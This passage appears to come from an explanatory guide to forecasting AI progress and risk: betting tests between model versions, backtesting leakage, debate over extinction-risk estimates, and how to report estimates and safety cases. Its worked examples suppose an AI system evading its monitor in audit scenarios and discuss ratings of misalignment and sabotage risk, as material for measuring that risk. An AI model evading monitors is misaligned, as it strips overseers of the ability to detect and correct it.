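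A team can use the old version as the forecaster and let the new one choose the bets. If the old version gives 30% and the new one 45%, the bet multiplies the sceptic's capital by 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 if the answer is "yes" and by 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.786 if it is "no". The bet is fair because the average of these factors, weighted by the old version's probabilities, is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.786 ≈ 1. The sceptic's capital is then the product in the table.

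Ville's inequality then limits false alarms. If the old version's probabilities are correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A team that rejects the old version when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if its probabilities are correct, however often the team checks the capital. Vovk suggests treating a capital above 10 as strong evidence against the forecaster and one above 100 as decisive.

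Small differences take many questions to detect with this method. Suppose the old version gives every question 30%, the new one gives 40%, and the correct probability is 40%. The natural logarithm of the capital then grows by an average of 0.023 per question, so the capital takes about 130 questions to reach 20. If the new version gave 60% and that were correct, it would take about 16 questions.

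High capital discredits the old version but doesn't show that the new one is good. If 60% of events happen, a new version that gives each event a 30% chance will quickly build up capital against an old version that gives each 10%, even though the new version is still badly calibrated. The new version can also lose all its capital on one question by giving 0% to something that happens. The team can prevent this by staking only half of the current capital on each question.

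Vovk extends the method to forecasts made several steps ahead by letting the sceptic settle part of the bet when the forecaster revises a forecast. If the forecasts obey the martingale property, the sceptic cannot reliably profit from these early settlements, so a sceptic who keeps winning has found a fault before the questions are resolved.

### How a worse version can look better

The most common mistake is to judge a new version by how well it fits past data, which its designers had already seen. METR showed how misleading a fit can be by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

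METR tried several other kinds of curve, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. To choose between them, it left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on those tasks. A curve with the same slope for every AI system did best, so letting each system have its own slope apparently added more noise than information. This check is useful for a team that can't wait for new outcomes. But the tasks left out came from the same collection as the others, so the check doesn't show whether a trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the existing results fit more than one path of future growth.

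Forecasters can also fit a new version of a model to their own expectations. Kokotajlo found that his three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation when he chose his. Such agreement would be more convincing if forecasters wrote down their inputs before running the calculation.

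Testing on past events is especially attractive when the forecaster is a language model, because a team can pretend that it is 2024 and get hundreds of scores in an afternoon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which such tests reveal the answers. One is the choice of questions. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester could not yet know that she had. At least 10% of the questions in one published data set were trivial to answer for similar reasons.

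Date-restricted searches also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. A language model's stated training cut-off is also unreliable. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 that its cut-off was November, it gave the date of that month's meeting between presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

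Leakage favours new versions because newer language models are more likely to have seen the answers. For example, a team's old version might use a language model from 2024 and its new version one from 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test, and assuming that a language model may know about anything up to its release date. Even with these precautions, the safest test uses events that have not happened yet.

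A forecaster can win a contest by gambling. If many questions depend on one election with even odds, a forecaster who answers as if one candidate is certain to win has a 50% chance of an excellent score, while a calibrated forecaster is sure of a mediocre one. A team that tries ten new versions of a model and keeps the best may be picking one that was overconfident and lucky, so it should test that version again on fresh questions.

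Later rounds of questions may also be easier. Suppose the old version scored 0.18 in a year when half of the events happened, and the new one scored 0.12 in a year when a tenth of them did. Giving the year's base rate as the forecast for every question would have scored 0.25 in the first year and 0.09 in the second. The new version therefore did worse than the base-rate forecast, which the old version beat, even though its score was lower and so better.

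Changes of definition are easy to miss when the name stays the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecast of "METR's time horizon" made in 2025 now needs a note on which version it refers to.

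Two figures may also match without measuring the same thing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI systems have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* places this finding several months ahead of AI 2027, which projected that AI would be speeding up software research by 1.9 times at the end of 2026. But METR's figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, and METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included systems Anthropic had not yet released, so the difference doesn't mean that progress sped up between the two reports.

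Several newspaper articles made a similar mistake with Kokotajlo's forecasts. They compared his old most likely year with his new median, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. In April 2025, he thought 2027 was the most likely year for some of the milestones, but his median for artificial general intelligence was 2028. By January 2026, that median was December 2030.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the following year, never edits a prediction after publishing it and never quietly revises a verdict. However, it grades its own predictions, and it warns readers to be suspicious of partial successes. Of the ten predictions it made in 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted.

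### A sample log

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new AI system will fail an audit. The system fails if it evades its monitor in at least 10 of 1,000 secret scenarios. The team's log for 2027 might look like this.

| Date | Version | What changed | Failures among comparable systems | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | First estimate, from all systems audited so far | 4 of 20 | 20% |
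| March | 1 | New evidence: four more audits, two of them failures | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| April | 2 | New estimation model: count only systems trained by the same method | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| July | 3 | New definition: 5 bad scenarios are now enough to fail | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| September | 3 | New AI system: the developer announces a successor | | New question |

The estimate rose by 30 points between January and July, but only 5 of those points came from new evidence. The team could measure how much its own revisions contributed because it had stored the number of bad scenarios in every past audit. In April, it ran both versions of the model on the same 24 audits and got 25% and 40%. In July, it recounted the same ten audits under the new threshold and found one more failure.

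The team keeps the original question when it adds the new threshold. Its forecast for 10 bad scenarios stays at 40%, and it records 50% as its forecast for 5. It also keeps running version 1, which still gives 25% for the original threshold. In September, the team opens a separate question about the successor, and its first estimate on that question will not count as a revision of anything in the table.

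When the audit of the original system is complete, the team can compare the scores of versions 1 and 2. A failure would multiply the sceptic's capital by 0.40 / 0.25, or 1.6, and a pass would multiply it by 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. At these odds, the capital would reach 20 only after six or seven failures in a row, so the team should use both versions on its other questions as well.

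## Deciding how much weight the number can bear

An estimate can pass every available check and still be too uncertain for the decision at hand. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is true of every published estimate of extinction risk from AI, and that governments should not base policy on any of them.

### The case against using the numbers

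A forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar things have happened. Forecasters call the group of similar cases a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they count. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

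A forecaster can also derive a probability from an accepted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because its risks depend on technical progress and governance. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control.

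Without a reference class or a theory, a forecaster can only point to a record of good forecasts. But if someone with a good record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe them.

The essay also gives reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some errors may make the estimates too low, but they set these aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their own numbers.

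They object to using forecasts of extinction to set public policy, but accept that the forecasts may be useful to researchers and companies. A government that stops people from releasing AI models openly, for example, owes those people an explanation, and they don't think a guess is good enough.

Reliable published estimates are also hard to find. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, Dickens (2025) looked for a combined forecast he could trust and did not find one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but the median probability that it will do so because humans can't control it was 10%, even though the first outcome includes the second.

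### What defenders reply

Defenders reply that every decision about a risk implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a developer could delay a release by a month to do more safety training. The delay would cost $20 million and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. If only money mattered, the delay would be worthwhile when

0.5 × probability of disaster × $10 billion > $20 million

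which means when the probability is above 0.4%. If the managers release the model immediately, they are acting as if the probability were lower, even if they say that nobody can know it.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, make a similar argument against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who want society to guard against rare disasters and doubt that forecasting tournaments can help. Even people who favour strong precautions ignore some far-fetched dangers. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle accelerators. Choosing which stories to ignore requires judging how probable they are, and an unstated judgment is hard to challenge or improve.

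Defenders also argue that words hide disagreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. The AI experts in the XPT, whom most people would call worried, put it at 3%.

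Narayanan and Kapoor use the same story to make the opposite point. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears.

A third reply is that numbers make people accountable. Someone who wrote in 2026 that AI posed "a serious risk" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Karger compares forecasts of extinction risk with surveys of expected inflation, which show how American forecasters' views have changed since the 1960s. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a way to score vague forecasts by first inferring the probabilities they imply, but a forecaster can always dispute the inference.

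### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, though doubts about doing so go back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). They also praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning. Karger accepts that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number". He says that American intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts partly because decision-makers wanted explanations.

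People disagree about what governments should do while estimates of AI risk are this poor. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also ask which policies would help if the risk is high.

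The reader seems to be right. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible will act the same as one that believes the risk is negligible. But this doesn't make the published estimates any better, because a decision may require a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well.

More usefully, Karger and colleagues suggest asking how accurate a forecast has to be to inform a decision in time. The developer in the example can answer that question. Suppose its safety team is confident that the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1%.

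| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $1 million | Half | 0.02% |
| A month's delay | $20 million | Half | 0.4% |
| Cancelling the release | $1 billion | All | 10% |

The developer should add the monitoring and should not cancel the release if the risk is anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. A better estimate within that range could affect only the decision about delaying the release.

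### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of independent events, and another gives each 0.1%. Each event that happens favours the first forecaster by a factor of 10, and each one that doesn't favours the second by a factor of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009. The second forecaster would lead by 20 to 1 after about 330 events in a row failed to happen, and a single event that did happen would then cut the lead to 2 to 1.

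If the right probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% on every question gets a better log score than one who says 0.1%, by an average of 0.0141 per question. If the right probability is 0.1%, the second forecaster does better by an average of 0.0067. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of either forecaster require a total difference of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes an average of about 210 questions in the first case and about 445 in the second.

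The Brier score improves very little when a forecaster correctly says 0.1% instead of 1%. The expected gain is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008 per question. Saying 62% instead of 60% about one event that happens gains as much as the forecaster can expect from making that improvement on nearly 200 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case that looks far worse. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better log score, a tester would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each. With the Brier score, the tester would need on the order of a trillion from each. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates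 rare risks.

Most of this difficulty comes from the design of the test, because luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 140,000 would be enough with the log score, and the two would disagree on only 1% of them. A tester who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would therefore need about 1,400. Someone who can find that many suitable questions can detect this kind of exaggeration, but an ordinary forecasting record won't reveal it.

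A special test of this kind would not answer the objection about reference classes, because a forecaster who can tell a 1% chance of a dam failure from a 0.1% chance may not be able to do the same for AI. Tetlock and colleagues also accept that methods for improving forecasts will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose writers thought the events were 10% to 90% likely.

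Forecasts of rare events also produce many false alarms. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise the alarm over 16% of the false ones, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. About three in four of the superforecasters' alarms will be right if half of the threats are real, but only about one in 320 if one threat in 1,000 is real. Tetlock and colleagues think forecasters should improve this trade-off and leave policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept.

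### Asking for small probabilities

People tend to overestimate rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. The way a question is asked can affect estimates even more. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger describes a survey of several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from all causes. When the researchers showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again, the medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for all causes.

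The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything about AI. The new numbers were not obviously better. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's revised estimate for all causes together. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left.

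An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tested this in either group.

Comparisons can also help. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger's own figure was about one in 50,000. In experiments on other hazards, comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events, but people still gave very different numbers depending on whether they had to answer as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000".

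In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as a research topic. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, using questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

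Until there are firmer results, a team can show half its members a list of comparison risks mostly larger than their first estimates, and the other half a list of mostly smaller ones. If the two halves then give 1% and 0.01%, the team's number depends heavily on how it asked the question.

Asking more people for a single number may not solve the problem. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' forecasts of quantities appear to be fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. In his simulations, averages of fat-tailed data did not always stabilize as he added more data. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so their average can't grow without limit, but a few people can still dominate it. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the average is 0.51%.

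### A point, a range, a set or a word

Suppose the developer's team has three models that estimate the chance of disaster at 0.1%, 0.4% and 1%. The team gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

The team could report only the weighted average, 0.37%. Readers could compare it with the 0.4% at which the delay becomes worthwhile, and someone could score it later. But the average alone doesn't show how sensitive the decision is to the weights. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average would be 0.46%, and the team would recommend the delay.

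Reporting the range from 0.1% to 1% alongside the average shows how far the team's estimation models disagree. The team should say that this is all the range shows, because readers may mistake it for a 90% range, like those that experts give for a measurable quantity. An experiment can show that such a quantity lies outside an expert's range, but whether or not a disaster happens, the outcome won't show whether its probability was between 0.1% and 1%.

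If the team can't justify any weights, it can report all three probabilities as equally admissible, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The team then recommends a measure only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the set, and rejects it only if it is worthwhile at none. This supports the monitoring, rules out cancelling the release, and leaves the delay undecided. That result honestly reflects the team's uncertainty, but the managers still have to decide whether to delay. The usual scoring rules also need a single number, so a team that reports only sets can't build up an ordinary track record.

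A word such as "low" avoids false precision, but readers can't compare it with 0.4% at all.

A forecaster who is unsure of the right probability should report the average of the possible values, weighted by their likelihood, rather than the most likely value. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% and thinks it might otherwise be 5% should report 0.51%. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that proper scoring rules reward this answer, although the forecaster's "true belief" might be closer to the median, 0.01%. The average is the right number for the decision about the delay because the expected damage depends on it.

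In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) considers experts' probabilities a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. A team that shares this view should publish its estimate alongside its test results, so that readers who distrust the estimate can still use the results.

### What "very low" means

AI developers mostly use words. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

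The two ratings suggest that Anthropic considers the later model riskier, but they don't show how much riskier. In the example above, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% would not change the decision about a month's delay, but an increase to 1% would. Two readers could accept both ratings and still disagree about which increase had occurred.

A verbal rating can still come from careful work. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" based on a written argument that drew on tests of the model and limits on what it could do undetected. Outsiders can inspect such an argument and challenge its weak points. But the argument doesn't establish a specific probability, and a developer has to rate many models before anyone can check how often harm follows a rating of "very low".

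A developer could make its verbal ratings more informative by publishing the range of probabilities each one covers. It could also ask several reviewers to read the argument behind a rating and write down a probability before they see the rating itself. If their answers ran from 0.01% to 5%, readers would learn that the argument had done little to narrow down the probability.

### Confidence in a safety case

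A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim depends on narrower ones, for example that tests would reveal a model's dangerous abilities and that the monitor would catch any attempt to misuse them.

One proposal for stating confidence is to give each narrower claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose the case needs four claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they are likely to fail together, it could be as high as 95%. It can't be lower than 80%, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the four 5% doubts, or 20%. Adding up the doubts is therefore a simple, cautious rule that works even if the claims aren't independent.

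This 20% is not the chance of a disaster, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The reviewers also need to estimate the risk if the argument fails. If the risk is 0.01% when all the claims are true and 2% when any of them is false, the overall risk is

0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 0.41%

This estimate is 41 times the figure that the argument supports, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such errors often dominate estimates of unlikely but severe risks. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the final number will always be partly a guess. Developers could still improve the guess by recording how often reviewers later find a serious flaw in a safety case.

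Another proposal is to leave out the overall number and list the specific doubts about the argument, with the evidence that resolved each one. Engineers can use the list to decide what to investigate next. But a long list of resolved doubts can look reassuring even if nobody has thought of the most important doubt.

### A form for reporting an estimate

A team can fit what a reader needs into a short table. The developer's team might report its estimate like this.

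| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the model cause at least $10 billion of damage within two years of release, if the developer keeps its planned safeguards and does not delay? Three named judges will decide. |
| Number | 0.37%. The team's three estimation models give 0.1%, 0.4% and 1%. |
| Checks passed | The members' answers to related questions, asked separately, were consistent. Their past estimates show no sign of overreaction to news. |
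| Checks failed or not done | Four of ten sealed experimental results fell outside the team's 90% ranges. Nobody has tested the members on rare events. |
| Evidence that would change it | The team gives a 5% chance that users will report a confirmed case of the model evading a monitor within six months. This would raise the estimate to 3%. Otherwise, it would fall to 0.23%. |
| Decisions for which the error matters | Extra monitoring is worthwhile and cancelling is not, anywhere between 0.1% and 1%. The decision to delay depends on the exact figure. |

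The question has to state which safeguards it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates why with an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect asteroids. Similarly, a low estimate that assumes a monitor will be running is no reason to switch the monitor off.

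The last row may be the most useful to the managers. An estimate of 0.37% is too close to 0.4% to settle whether to delay, especially when the team's ranges have proved too narrow. The managers could pay for more evidence if it would arrive before the release. Otherwise, they have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it is fair to save the developer $20 million by leaving the public with a risk that a month's work would halve.
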